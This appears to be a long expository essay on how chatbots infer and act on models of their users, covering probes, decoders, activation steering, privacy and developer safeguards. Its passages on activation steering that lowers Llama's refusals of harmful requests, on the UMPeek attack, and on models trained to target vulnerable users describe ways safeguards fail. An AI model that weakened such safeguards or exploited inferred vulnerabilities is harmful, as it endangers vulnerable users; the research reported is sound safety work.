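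Nineteen people used the dashboard to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. But 17 of the 19 people were under 35 and 16 were students or researchers, so their age and education were fairly easy to guess. Over all turns, the probes were right more often about men (70.4%) than about women (58.6%), but with only 8 men and 11 women, a few people could account for the gap.

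Participants also used the controls to look for bias. One asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to 8 days when he set his socioeconomic status lower. Three people reported getting more detailed answers with their gender set to male. A chatbot's answers can vary between attempts, but these anecdotes suggest what users might find if they could run such comparisons. Most participants wanted to see the user model, though five found it uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy.

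The dashboard worked with a single model. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up presented in 2025, reported similar user models in several other chatbots whose weights anyone can download.

### Revealed belief and two tests

One man in the dashboard study kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the probe had classified him as female. The probe had correctly detected the chatbot's misclassification of him, which determined the advice he got.

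Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, built Transluce's method around this distinction. They compared their readings with the model's revealed belief, which they measured from its answers. They continued a conversation with requests whose answers depend on the attribute, such as "Where can I renew my driver's license?" for nationality. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged which value each answer assumed, or whether it assumed none. Averaging the judge's probabilities over the answers gives the revealed belief:

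revealed belief in a value = average over answers of P(judge picks that value)

If the judge is certain that eight of ten answers to the wedding guest assume the guest is a woman, and that the other two make no assumption about gender, the revealed belief in "woman" is 0.8.

Choi and colleagues required a reading to pass two tests, consistency and control. A reading is consistent if it matches the model's revealed belief, so the correct reading for the wedding guest is "woman", although he is a man. It passes the control test if changing the activations to change the reading also changes the model's behaviour, so that when the reading becomes "man", the model recommends a suit.

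A reading can be consistent without giving control. A probe might be detecting that the man asked about skin care, which could accompany the suggestion of a dress without causing it. The researchers acknowledge that passing both tests would not prove they had found the model's one true representation of the user, which may not exist. Passing both would still be enough, for most purposes, to predict what the model will do.

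### Training a decoder

Each probe can answer only the question it was trained on, but a decoder can answer others because it is itself a language model. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the decoder approach that Choi and colleagues used.

Researchers made a copy of the model they wanted to study. They gave the copy a row of question marks followed by a question, such as "What does the model think the user's gender is?" They then replaced the copy's activations for the question marks with activations from the original model, taken while it processed the user's message. They trained the copy to answer the question from those activations.

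Training requires many examples with known answers. The researchers listed 80 user attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values, and generated hidden instructions that revealed a value, such as "The user is a mother of 2 children". They paired these with questions whose answers should depend on the attribute. They kept a pair only if the model's answers fitted the intended value, and fitted it better than answers given without the instruction. The second condition matters because a model may assume that a user is American regardless of the instruction.

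This filtering removed about 80% of the candidates for Llama 3.1 8B, leaving 78,964 examples, and about 74% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, leaving 109,514. Other language models then wrote questions and answers about each example. The researchers trained the decoders on 74 of the attributes and held back gender, age group, religious affiliation, region, employment status and marital status for testing.

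The decoder received activations only from the user's question, not from the hidden instruction, so it couldn't copy "mother of 2 children". It had to detect how that information had affected the model's processing of the question. Even so, these were easy cases because the model had been given information about the user and had visibly used it, whereas the wedding guest only asked about skin care.

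### How well the decoder reads

The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with chatbots by people who had also answered a survey about themselves. The revealed belief was hard to establish because the follow-up request could influence the answer. When the researchers asked Llama to "write a story about me", the main character was nearly always female. They found two requests that were not heavily biased, one for a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and one for an obituary, but these worked only for gender and only with the 8B model. They kept the conversations in which both requests produced the same gender.

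With the 8B model, the decoder's reading matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on users' actual gender did, which supports the argument for training on what the model assumes. But the decoder would still misread the model's assumption for roughly one in four users like the wedding guest.

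The value of these scores also depends on how well guessing would do. If nearly all the users were men or women, a coin toss would match their gender about half the time, so 61% is a modest improvement. The 73% looks better, but if the model had assumed that 65% of users were women, answering "woman" every time would have scored 65%.

With the 70B model, the decoder matched users' actual gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% for asking the model an open question and 6% for asking it a multiple-choice question. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Random guessing would probably have done about as well as the decoder. The decoder may have been accurately reading the model's false assumptions about users, as the dashboard's probe did with the man who was offered dresses. The researchers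 couldn't check this because they had no revealed belief for this model to compare with the decoder's output.

Asking the model often worked well for less sensitive attributes, especially with multiple-choice questions. The decoders' main advantage over asking was on gender, perhaps because models are less likely to answer questions about it. The decoders also did better than probes on kinds of text that were not in the training data of either. That comparison somewhat favoured the decoders, because the probes received activations from only five tokens (words or word fragments).

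### Changing what the model assumes

To change an assumption, Choi and colleagues worked backwards from the decoder's answers. For the wedding guest, they would first have another model write ten questions with answers that fit a man, such as "What is the user's gender?" with the answer "male". They would then calculate how a tiny change in each activation would affect the decoder's probability of giving those answers. This set of effects is called the gradient. Each step moves the activations a little in the direction that makes the answers more likely:

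new activations = old activations + step size × gradient

The researchers took 20 such steps with a standard method that adjusts the step size separately for each number. They then put the final activations back into the original model and checked how it responded.

The tests used artificial self-descriptions rather than real conversations. In one, the user says they can't start the day without kimchi stew and asks for a Wikipedia-style summary of their life. Steering should change the country the model names in the summary, just as it should change the wedding guest's dress to a suit.

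Success depended on how many layers the decoder used. When it used all of them, its reading changed almost at once, and the model's behaviour followed more gradually. When it used only one middle layer, its reading changed as intended but the model's behaviour changed much less, possibly because the other layers still carried the original assumption.

The single-layer decoder was often as good at predicting the model's behaviour, so a developer who checked only its predictions could believe they had corrected the assumption about the wedding guest while the chatbot went on recommending dresses. Similarly, a decoder trained on the more general data from *LatentQA* read the self-descriptions almost perfectly but was worse at steering the model.

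In another experiment, the researchers looked for neurons, individual units within the model, that strongly influenced whether it wrote "France", "India" or "South Korea" as the user's country. They found between 8 and 26 for each country. Strengthening these neurons made the model more likely to name that country, and the decoder's reading changed along with the model's behaviour, although the decoder had not been trained on such edits. Here the single-layer decoder did as well as the one that used every layer. This is stronger evidence than the gradient experiment because the researchers chose the neurons for their effect on the model, not on the decoder, though they tested only three countries.

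Transluce has released its decoders, so other researchers can check the results on new data. The decoders work only with the 2024 Llama models they were trained on. Applying the method to ChatGPT or Claude would require activations that their developers do not make public.

### Making a decoder's answer easier to check

A decoder's answer can be fluent but wrong, and it doesn't show what it was based on. Huang and colleagues, also at Transluce, addressed this by restricting what the decoder receives. Their predictive concept decoder adds an encoder that has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts and passes on only the 16 most active for each token. The decoder must base its answer on these, and a person can look up what they appear to represent.

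The encoder and decoder first trained together on web text. The encoder received activations from 16 tokens, and the decoder predicted the next 16 tokens. Training favoured concepts that helped with this prediction, so this stage needed no labelled examples. The decoder then learned to answer questions about users, using 78 of the 80 attributes from the earlier study and leaving out gender and age. After enough training on web text, it did about as well on gender and age as a decoder that received all the activations.

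The concepts can be informative but need some interpretation. When the hidden instruction described the user as a woman and she asked about brain fog, the active concepts included "her" and "she". For a man who asked about hormonal imbalances, they included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". If a concept for dresses were active for the wedding guest, the model might have assumed he was a woman, or the concept might be active only because he had asked about clothes.

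Some concept descriptions are too broad to confirm much. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's output mentioned legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues found support for the mention of liability in 48 of 50 cases, because an active concept's description included legal contexts. But that description also covered full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have been active for other reasons.

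The 16-concept limit also made a decoder worse at revealing the secret shortcut on the prime-number questions. More training helped the limited version, but measures of how understandable its concepts were began to level off.

### Removing an assumption

The wedding guest might not want the chatbot to assume any gender. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tried to remove assumptions rather than replace them. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including two from the newer Qwen3 family, on pairs of artificial conversations. One conversation in each pair contained hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and the other contained neutral details. Both ended with a request for five films.

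Subtracting a model's activations in the neutral conversation from those in the conversation with hints shows how the hints changed them. The larger this difference was, the more the recommended films tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87, though the correlation was weak where the hints had little effect on the films. Hints associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations in all five models, but hints associated with White users did not change them in any.

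To remove an assumption, the researchers averaged these differences to find a direction and took that direction out of the activations. If u is a direction of length 1 and h is the list of activations, the calculation is:

h_new = h − (h · u)u

If h has just two activations, (3, 4), and the direction u is (1, 0), removing the part of h that points along u gives (0, 4). The second activation stays the same.

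Removing the direction often reduced the effect of the hints more than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that occasionally increased stereotyping. Removal left the models' scores on general tests largely unchanged. These results are good evidence that the activations influenced the recommendations, though the researchers tried removal only on the three smallest models and mainly looked at films.

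Removing one assumption without changing others was harder, and whether it worked depended on the model and the attribute. For example, if the wedding guest were 15, a developer might want to remove the assumption about his gender but keep the one about his age, so that the chatbot didn't suggest a cocktail.

### Emotions, trust and intentions

The Transluce study mentions a model that infers its user is paranoid and then reinforces their fears, but its reported tests cover only gender, age, country or region, religion, work and marital status, not psychological states. Fear can change within a conversation and can be harder to infer from a single answer, so a method that detects which gender a model assumes might not detect that it assumes the user is afraid.

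Holmov and colleagues examined assumptions about the user that are more relevant to personal advice. Their 13 attributes included the user's emotional state (such as stressed, angry or sad), trust in AI, and whether the user wanted the truth or confirmation. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and two newer open models of similar size, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

The researchers had a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, and recorded the probability it gave each option. They then compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression and insertion until the second copy gave similar answers. The 128 numbers therefore had to contain what the model had inferred about the user, in a form that could influence its answers.

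Editing those numbers changed Llama's answers about the user as intended in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for steering the uncompressed activations and 13% for a random change. The advantage over steering uncompressed activations was smaller in the other two models. The edits also changed, on average, 37% of Llama's answers about attributes that the researchers had not meant to change. An edit meant to make Llama describe the wedding guest as a man could therefore also change its answers about how stressed or wealthy the guest was.

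In these experiments, a "belief" is the model's answer to a direct multiple-choice question, which may differ from the assumption behind its advice. The choice of question can change the result considerably. Holmov and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B took its user to be male by default, though with low confidence, whereas Choi and colleagues found that the model's stories about "me" nearly always had a female character. The default depends partly on the conversations that Holmov and colleagues used, but the contrast is a reason to check a reading of the model's beliefs against several kinds of behaviour. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* also reports a systematic gap between how models represent psychological constructs and how they behave.

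Holmov and colleagues shifted Llama's internal representation of a user's intentions from hostile towards harmless, and its refusal rate for the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Steering its representation of the user's gender had little more effect than a random change. A model's picture of its user can therefore affect safety as well as style, and someone with access to the activations could change it to weaken a safeguard.

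In all three models, the direction for a harmless user was almost the same as the direction for a user who trusts AI. A developer might therefore find it hard to make a chatbot more careful with trusting users without also changing what it refuses.

The same study raises doubts about training probes on artificial hints. Probes trained on statements and stereotypes that the researchers had inserted into prompts scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.43 on the inferences that Llama made from ordinary conversations. Probes trained on those inferences scored about 0.7, though they had the advantage of training on the same kinds of conversations and answers that the test used. The dashboard's probes did reasonably well with real people after training on artificial conversations, but a high score on artificial hints is still weak evidence that a probe will work in someone's private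 chat.

Testing whether a chatbot has assumed that a user is paranoid would require better follow-up questions as well as realistic conversations. A chatbot that suggests a dress to the wedding guest has fairly clearly assumed that the guest is a woman. But a chatbot that agrees with a man who suspects his neighbour of spying on him may have inferred that he is paranoid, or it may have accepted his story. Asking it to draft a note to the man's doctor might show which, because a chatbot that had accepted the story would have less reason to describe the spying as a symptom.

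## Must developers understand the user model to prevent harm?

If a chatbot feeds the fears of the man who suspects his neighbour of spying, because it has inferred that he is paranoid, a developer who tests it only on typical users may never find out. Cases like this motivate an argument that developers must understand how a model represents its user:

1. People rely on language models in private matters.
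2. The right answer can depend on who is asking.
3. Models act on what they infer about the person asking.
4. Those inferences can be false, hidden or misused.
5. Checking a model's answers misses some of the resulting harm.
6. So developers must be able to inspect the inferences if they are to prevent the harm.

The conclusion could mean that developers can't prevent this harm without inspecting the user model, or only that inspecting it would reveal some harm they would otherwise miss. Choi and colleagues argue for something close to the second, weaker claim. They call reading the user model an important safety problem because deception, sycophancy and bias can all depend on that model, but they don't say that nothing else would work. If inspection is necessary, nobody should offer a chatbot for personal advice yet, because nobody can read a user model reliably.

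### Does the right answer depend on the user?

The first premise needs little defence, since three in four participants in the UK AI Security Institute's trial said they had followed the model's advice. Direct evidence for the second comes from *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and having nobody to turn to. Another language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

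The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user, 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability, and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for a highly vulnerable client. The pattern held for all three models and both subjects. But the researchers didn't check the ratings against experts' judgement. A judge that has read about someone's debts and illness may be more likely to rate an answer unsafe, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

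*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) found a similar result in eight models that process both images and text. Their answers scored higher on all five safety measures when the models had information about the user's background. One measure was personalization, on which a model could hardly do well without knowing anything about the user.

More information about a user can also make a model less safe. According to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), a chatbot that draws on earlier conversations can mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one. For instance, if a user has often mentioned teaching chemistry, the chatbot might treat her question about making a poison as preparation for a lesson.

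The second premise is therefore true of many personal questions, but by itself it shows only that the model needs relevant facts about the user. A chatbot could get those facts by asking, without its developer looking at its activations.

### Do models misuse what they infer?

Experiments support the third premise, that models act on their inferences. When researchers changed how Llama 3.1 8B represented its user's intentions, it refused harmful requests less often. But when other researchers compared answers to real users of different ages and ethnicities, most of the differences were small.

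The evidence for the fourth premise is stronger on false and hidden inferences than on misuse. Small models have inferred the wrong gender from a user's hobbies, and have rarely named a user's race when asked, even when the stories they wrote assumed one. Choi and colleagues suggest a possible misuse, in which a model could give worse answers to people who are unlikely to check them, such as novice programmers.

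In experiments, models have used customers' money worries to sell them a worse option, but the customers had disclosed those worries and hidden instructions had told the models what to sell. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to target vulnerable users without such instructions, but those users were simulated. None of these experiments found a commercial chatbot exploiting a weakness it had inferred itself. This may be because such exploitation is rare or hard to detect.

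### What can developers learn from answers alone?

The argument depends most on the fifth premise. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed the targeting that Williams and colleagues had produced, which supports the premise. But the researchers could see the targeting in the chatbot's answers to two users who differed only in their character traits. Another language model could also recognize the harmful answers in the therapy setting, although it was less reliable with subtler manipulation, such as talking customers out of a booking. So checking answers can work if testers simulate the right users.

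*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes this kind of test. Each simulated user has a mental health problem and wants something from the conversation. One has depression, plays down suicidal thoughts and invites the chatbot to agree that no help is needed. Another suspects that people are monitoring them and wants the chatbot to confirm it. A developer could use a test like this to find out how its chatbot treats the man with the suspicious neighbour without examining the model's activations.

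Testing with simulated users can miss harms because testers have to guess which users to simulate. Suppose users differ in 20 yes-or-no traits. Testing each trait takes 20 comparisons and testing every pair takes 190, but the traits can combine in 2²⁰ ways, which is more than a million. If a chatbot encourages delusions only in users who are lonely, sleepless and religious, testers could easily miss it. A decoder that can answer open questions might reveal that the chatbot is responding to those three traits. This is the strongest argument for inspecting the user model, but it is still hypothetical because Transluce's published tests did not cover psychological states.

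Inspecting the user model can also give false reassurance. The smaller models that Aquilina and colleagues tested seldom directed delusional users to help, yet when the researchers asked, the models recognized moderate distress at least 88% of the time in the most dangerous part of the conversations. A decoder that found the same correct inference could have persuaded a developer that a model was handling the conversation well, when only its replies to the user showed that it wasn't.

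Developers can reduce harm by training a model on its behaviour, without reading its activations. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely supported delusions, and Aquilina and colleagues think this may be partly because of training examples that comfort people without endorsing their beliefs, though they can't confirm this from the outside. Anthropic also used answers rather than activations to train against sycophancy, and this training may have helped to halve it in difficult relationship conversations.

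Developers can also remove some of the incentive to target people. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers, so it can't learn to exploit one rater's weaknesses. A user's messages contain much more information about that user. A developer that stops rewarding the model for users' thumbs-up ratings may therefore prevent some targeting without finding out whom the model would have targeted.

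If preventing harm means making it much rarer, these examples count against the claim that inspection is necessary. If it means ruling out every hidden case, neither checking answers nor using today's probes and decoders is enough. The weaker claim that inspection is useful still holds. When Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training data, the chatbot did better on standard tests but remained almost as harmful to the users it targeted. A developer who relied on those tests would have had good reason to want a second source of evidence.

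### Asking the user

Asking a user is often simpler than inferring the answer. If it's unclear whether a user wants a suit or a dress for a wedding, a chatbot can ask what they like to wear. The user then knows what the chatbot is taking into account and can correct it.

In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the client to each question. For highly vulnerable clients, the safety of the answers rose from about 3 to almost 4, still a point below the rating from a judge that knew nothing about the client. The results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and the ones that users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were very similar, so people seem to have a good idea of what matters. The experiment didn't include a chatbot that asked its own questions, which might have done better.

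Asking users works badly when they don't know the answer or don't want to give it. A man who suspects his neighbour of watching him may sincerely say that he isn't paranoid, and someone who is hiding suicidal thoughts may say they are fine. But the chatbot doesn't always need to know whether a user is ill. It can tell the man that it can't judge from his description whether the neighbour is watching him, explain how to check his phone, and ask whether the worry is keeping him awake. That would be a reasonable answer whether he is ill or his neighbour is spying on him.

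Aquilina and colleagues gave four open models a fixed safety instruction that required no assessment of the user. The instruction raised by 71% the odds that the models would direct people to help, but it did not clearly reduce their support for delusions. Only guidance based on an assessment of the user's delusions clearly reduced that support, so assessing a user's state has some benefit if the assessment is right.

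### Privacy and consent

A model's inferences about a user exist briefly as numbers in a calculation. If a company reads them and saves the result, it can create a record that a particular person is probably suicidal, which is sensitive health information that the person may never have told anyone.

Keeping such a record secret may not be enough. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack called UMPeek, which uses the choices an assistant makes for someone to infer what it has stored about them. For example, if an assistant plans dinner parties and never suggests wine, a colleague who sees the menus might guess that its user has had treatment for alcoholism. The paper uses "user model" to mean stored information rather than activations, but a saved note about someone's vulnerability would also be stored information.

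Much of this objection applies to monitoring real users rather than inspecting models. A developer can run a decoder on conversations with simulated users or consenting volunteers, and learn how its model treats vulnerable people without examining anyone's private chats. The case for inspection depends only on this kind of testing, so a developer who wants to monitor everyone's conversations must justify that separately.

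Modelling users also needs their meaningful consent. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) distinguish explicit signals, such as stated preferences, from implicit ones, such as cues in the conversation. They warn that profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a model learns someone's traits implicitly. Ticking a box at sign-up isn't enough, because people can't know what a model will infer later. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that separate disclosures can together reveal things people don't expect.

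A company could instead ask permission for one specific use, such as offering crisis support, and let users see and delete what it infers about them. Choi and colleagues propose showing users what the model has inferred about them and blocking adaptation to traits they didn't mean to disclose. But to block adaptation to depression, the software may first have to detect that a user is depressed. The block could also stop the chatbot from being gentler with someone who needs it.

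A company could also use the same reading for profit. If a chatbot can tell that a woman is lonely, it can suggest that she ring a friend or offer her a subscription when she is most likely to accept. Kirk and colleagues warn that companies could use personalized models for highly persuasive advertising, which is particularly damaging when people don't notice it. Companies can already look for lonely customers in the text of their chats, but a decoder could increase the danger if it were more accurate. A developer that reads users' vulnerability for safety should at least keep the results from its sales and advertising staff and let outsiders check that it does.

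### What to do when most flags are wrong

The false alarms that make OpenAI's count of users in crisis uncertain matter even more if a company acts on each flag. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 Claude conversations. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 30,000 conversations, the results would be:

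| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely vulnerable | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 1,495 | 28,405 | 29,900 |
| Total | 1,585 | 28,415 | 30,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,585 flags are right, or about 6%. In general, if r is the share of conversations with severe vulnerability, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags, then:

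share of flags that are right = r × c / (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

For half the flags to be right, the detector would have to cut its false flags from 5% of other conversations to 0.3%. Catching more of the vulnerable people would help much less. Even if it caught all 100, only 6.3% of the flags would be right.

The 5% figure is invented, and real detectors' error rates vary widely. The grader that Sharma and colleagues used marked only about 1 in 300 conversations as severe, so it wrongly marked at most that many. When Aquilina and colleagues had models look for delusions, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who had none. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages.

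The share of correct flags also depends on what the detector looks for. Sharma and colleagues found moderate vulnerability in roughly another 1 in 55 conversations. If the detector counted those too, about 28% of its flags would be correct. For rarer conditions, that share is much lower. *Speaking to No One* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages include possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, only about 1 in 550 flags from the same detector would be correct. The same formula applies to software that predicts whether a user is a child, but more of its flags would be correct because children are probably much more common than people in an acute crisis.

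Detectors for rare conditions are also harder to build, because there are fewer examples to learn from. When Holmov and colleagues tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B, they left out 6 of the 44 possible attribute values because the training data contained too few examples of them.

If only 6% of flags are right, only about one in 17 flagged people needs the developer's response. Some responses are still acceptable at that error rate. The chatbot can ask how the person is coping, mention a helpline in a sentence, stop trying to sell anything and take more care not to confirm an unsupported suspicion. A wrongly flagged user loses a few seconds and may be a little annoyed. Someone who has ten ordinary conversations a week would see an unnecessary helpline about once a fortnight, which is probably tolerable if the chatbot still answers the question.

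The company should not lock the account, call the police, contact relatives or refuse to help with a job application. It also should not label the person as unstable and apply the label to later conversations. Some models already do worse on harmless tasks when a user mentions a mental health condition, and a hidden label could have the same effect on people who had mentioned nothing. Protecting people from their own decisions can also be patronizing. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, "however well-intentioned".

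A second check could justify a stronger response. If it also caught 90% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the false ones, it would leave 81 correct flags and about 75 false ones, so just over half would be right. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Both could easily flag a novelist's draft of a suicide note. Asking the user may be a better second check than running another classifier, because the novelist can explain. If the user seems to be in immediate danger, the chatbot can offer to connect them to a crisis service and let them decide.

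The detector missed ten vulnerable people, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. These people will get the chatbot's ordinary answers, so those answers have to be safe for them too.

### Would a fully informed user agree?

An accurate inference can still lead to an adaptation that works against the user. Choi and colleagues' rule of thumb is that an adaptation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. A tourist would probably be pleased to learn that a chatbot had quoted prices in euros because she mentioned the Eiffel Tower, but an airline customer would not be pleased to learn that a chatbot had used his money troubles to talk him out of a refund.

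The test allows for differences between people. One woman may want a chatbot to remember her divorce while another may not, and both can be right. Developers can also measure whether an adaptation passes by explaining it to volunteers and asking if they approve.

But what people approve of isn't always good for them, particularly when they are children. A 13-year-old might endorse a character that keeps him talking until two in the morning, even after someone has explained how it does so. He can understand the explanation without being able to judge what a year of lost sleep would do to him. Asking his parents instead solves this problem but creates others. For example, a girl who wants advice about coming out may have good reason not to involve her parents. Developers have to consider children's interests directly and give children's views more weight as they grow older.

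The test fails differently for someone in a crisis. To be fully informed, the man who suspects his neighbour of spying on him would have to know that his neighbour isn't, if that is the truth. If he has a delusion, he won't accept this however clearly the chatbot explains it, so he might reject a careful answer and endorse one that makes him worse.

One solution is to ask what the user would endorse when well. Some psychiatric patients already write instructions for their own future crises, and a chatbot could let users do the same. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask it to suggest calling her sister if she stops sleeping and starts making grand plans. Most people will not have left instructions, so the developer has to guess what they would have wanted. A wrong guess, like a false flag, does less harm when the response is mild and easy to undo.

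Endorsement also leaves out everyone except the user. A man might fully approve of a chatbot that uses its knowledge of his jealousy to help him track his former girlfriend, but she would not. To address this, Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control in their work on the bounds of personalization. The law sets the outer limits, each company adds its own rules within them, and users can adapt the model within both. A lower level can't override a higher one, so the man's approval wouldn't count if the law or the company forbade the tracking.

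Their examples mostly concern content that no user should be able to get, such as incitement to genocide. Protecting vulnerable users requires a different kind of limit, because the same sentence can be harmless to one person and exploitative to another. "This offer ends tonight" is ordinary advertising, but it becomes exploitative when a chatbot chooses it because the customer seems desperate. A limit on content would have to ban or allow the sentence for everyone, so the rule has to cover how the chatbot uses its inference about the customer. It could allow a chatbot to be gentler with someone who seems desperate but forbid it to press them harder.

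Kirk and colleagues also do not claim that users would, on reflection, endorse the results of personalization, particularly when a model adapts to implicit signals. A developer therefore can't treat people's continued use of a chatbot as proof that they would approve of how it adapts to them. The developer has to tell users what the chatbot is doing and ask whether they approve.

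## What do developers do to protect users, and does it work?

Most of the safeguards that developers describe publicly respond to signs that are easier to observe than a model's activations, such as a message about suicide, a session that has gone on for hours, or an account that seems to belong to a teenager. Developers publish many test scores for their models' replies, but much less about whether the alerts, reminders and restrictions help users.

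### When someone seems to be in crisis

The most basic safeguard is to refer people to outside help. OpenAI says in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that it trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to show local helplines instead. Nield's *I Analyzed the Seven Biggest AI Chatbots* (November 2026) reports that Google's Gemini also offers quick links to support.

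Models handle a single, clearly worrying message well. When Anthropic tested three Claude models from late 2025 on artificial requests of this kind, the models responded appropriately at least 98.6% of the time. They also refused fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests on related topics, such as research on suicide prevention, so the high scores didn't come from refusing everything.

OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. This protects people who have chosen a model that handles distress badly, but only if the software detects that the conversation is sensitive. The switch can also change the chatbot's manner just when the user is most upset.

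During long sessions, ChatGPT may suggest taking a break, but questions at the end of its replies can work against that suggestion by inviting the user to continue. Some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed complained that their chatbots kept asking more questions, and one had told a chatbot to shut up. OpenAI could test whether the reminders work by showing them to a random half of the people in long sessions and comparing when the two halves stop.

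### Telling a parent or a friend

Some safeguards bring in another person. In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents when their teenagers discuss self-harm with its AI (Moon, 2026, *Meta will alert parents if their teens discuss self harm*). OpenAI already sent such alerts to parents who had linked their ChatGPT account to their child's. In August, it launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds and added alerts about eating disorders (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is off limits, but they can't read the conversations.

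The alerts reach only parents who have linked their accounts. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an independent assessment, notes that teenagers whose accounts aren't linked still get the teen version. Teenagers can also unlink their accounts. Common Sense Media argues that similar controls on social media have done little for most families, who tend not to understand them or switch them on.

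If one parent in five links accounts and the software detects 80% of serious episodes, the alerts would cover 16% of the teenagers in serious trouble. Perfect detection would raise that only to 20%, whereas doubling the number of linked accounts would raise it to 32%. An alert can also do harm if the parent who receives it is causing the teenager's distress.

OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact for adults in May 2026. A user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up but includes none of the chat.

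This design avoids several of the problems with acting on automated flags. The user agrees to it beforehand, a person reviews each flag, and the message reveals little. But it can't help people who never set it up, including those too isolated to have anyone to nominate. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour, which could be too slow for someone in immediate danger, so users still need the helplines.

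Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s is more drastic. Earlier tests had found that the company's guardrails for teenagers were easy to get around, according to *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’*. With a ban, the company no longer needs guardrails that work in every conversation with a teenager, but it does need to identify which users are teenagers. The same tests found that users could easily get past age gates too.

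### Guessing a user's age

Age prediction in ChatGPT is the clearest case of a developer inferring something about its users to protect them. When OpenAI announced it in January 2026, the signals included how long an account had existed, the times of day when the user was active, their usage patterns and their stated age. The system may also consider the general topics a person talks about, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

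If OpenAI's system estimates that someone is under 18, it moves them to ChatGPT for Teens, even if they gave an adult's date of birth when they signed up. The teen version limits sexual and violent content. It is also meant to avoid using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. Google also uses age estimation to identify some of Gemini's younger users. Nield reports that Google's protections for these users include stopping Gemini from taking on a persona and guarding against emotional dependence.

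These signals are indirect, so mistakes are inevitable. A teacher checking algebra exercises at four in the afternoon may look like a pupil, and a 15-year-old helping with a family business's accounts may look like an adult. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that more than a few adult subscribers ended up in the teen version. OpenAI acknowledges that the system isn't perfect, but its help page gives no error rate.

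Knowing the system's error rates would help us estimate how many users it puts in the wrong version. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system recognizes 90% of them and misclassifies 5% of adults. It would put 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the teen version and leave 10 teenagers in the adult version. Two-thirds of its decisions to restrict someone would be right, compared with 6% in the earlier example of a crisis detector.

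OpenAI could catch some of those 10 by restricting accounts on weaker evidence, but it would also restrict more adults. Adults who can't get an answer because they were wrongly restricted have a reason to complain, but teenagers with adult access don't, so news stories and appeals reveal almost nothing about the teenagers the system has missed.

Adults can appeal OpenAI's age prediction through an outside company, Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the image. Once someone proves they are an adult, OpenAI stops predicting their age. They can also email OpenAI to object to how it uses their data to predict age.

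Adults who dislike being profiled have a poor alternative, showing their face or ID to another company. Biometric Update criticized OpenAI for promoting the service as "fast" and "simple" without using plain labels such as "biometrics" or "facial recognition". The current help page at least states what Persona may ask for.

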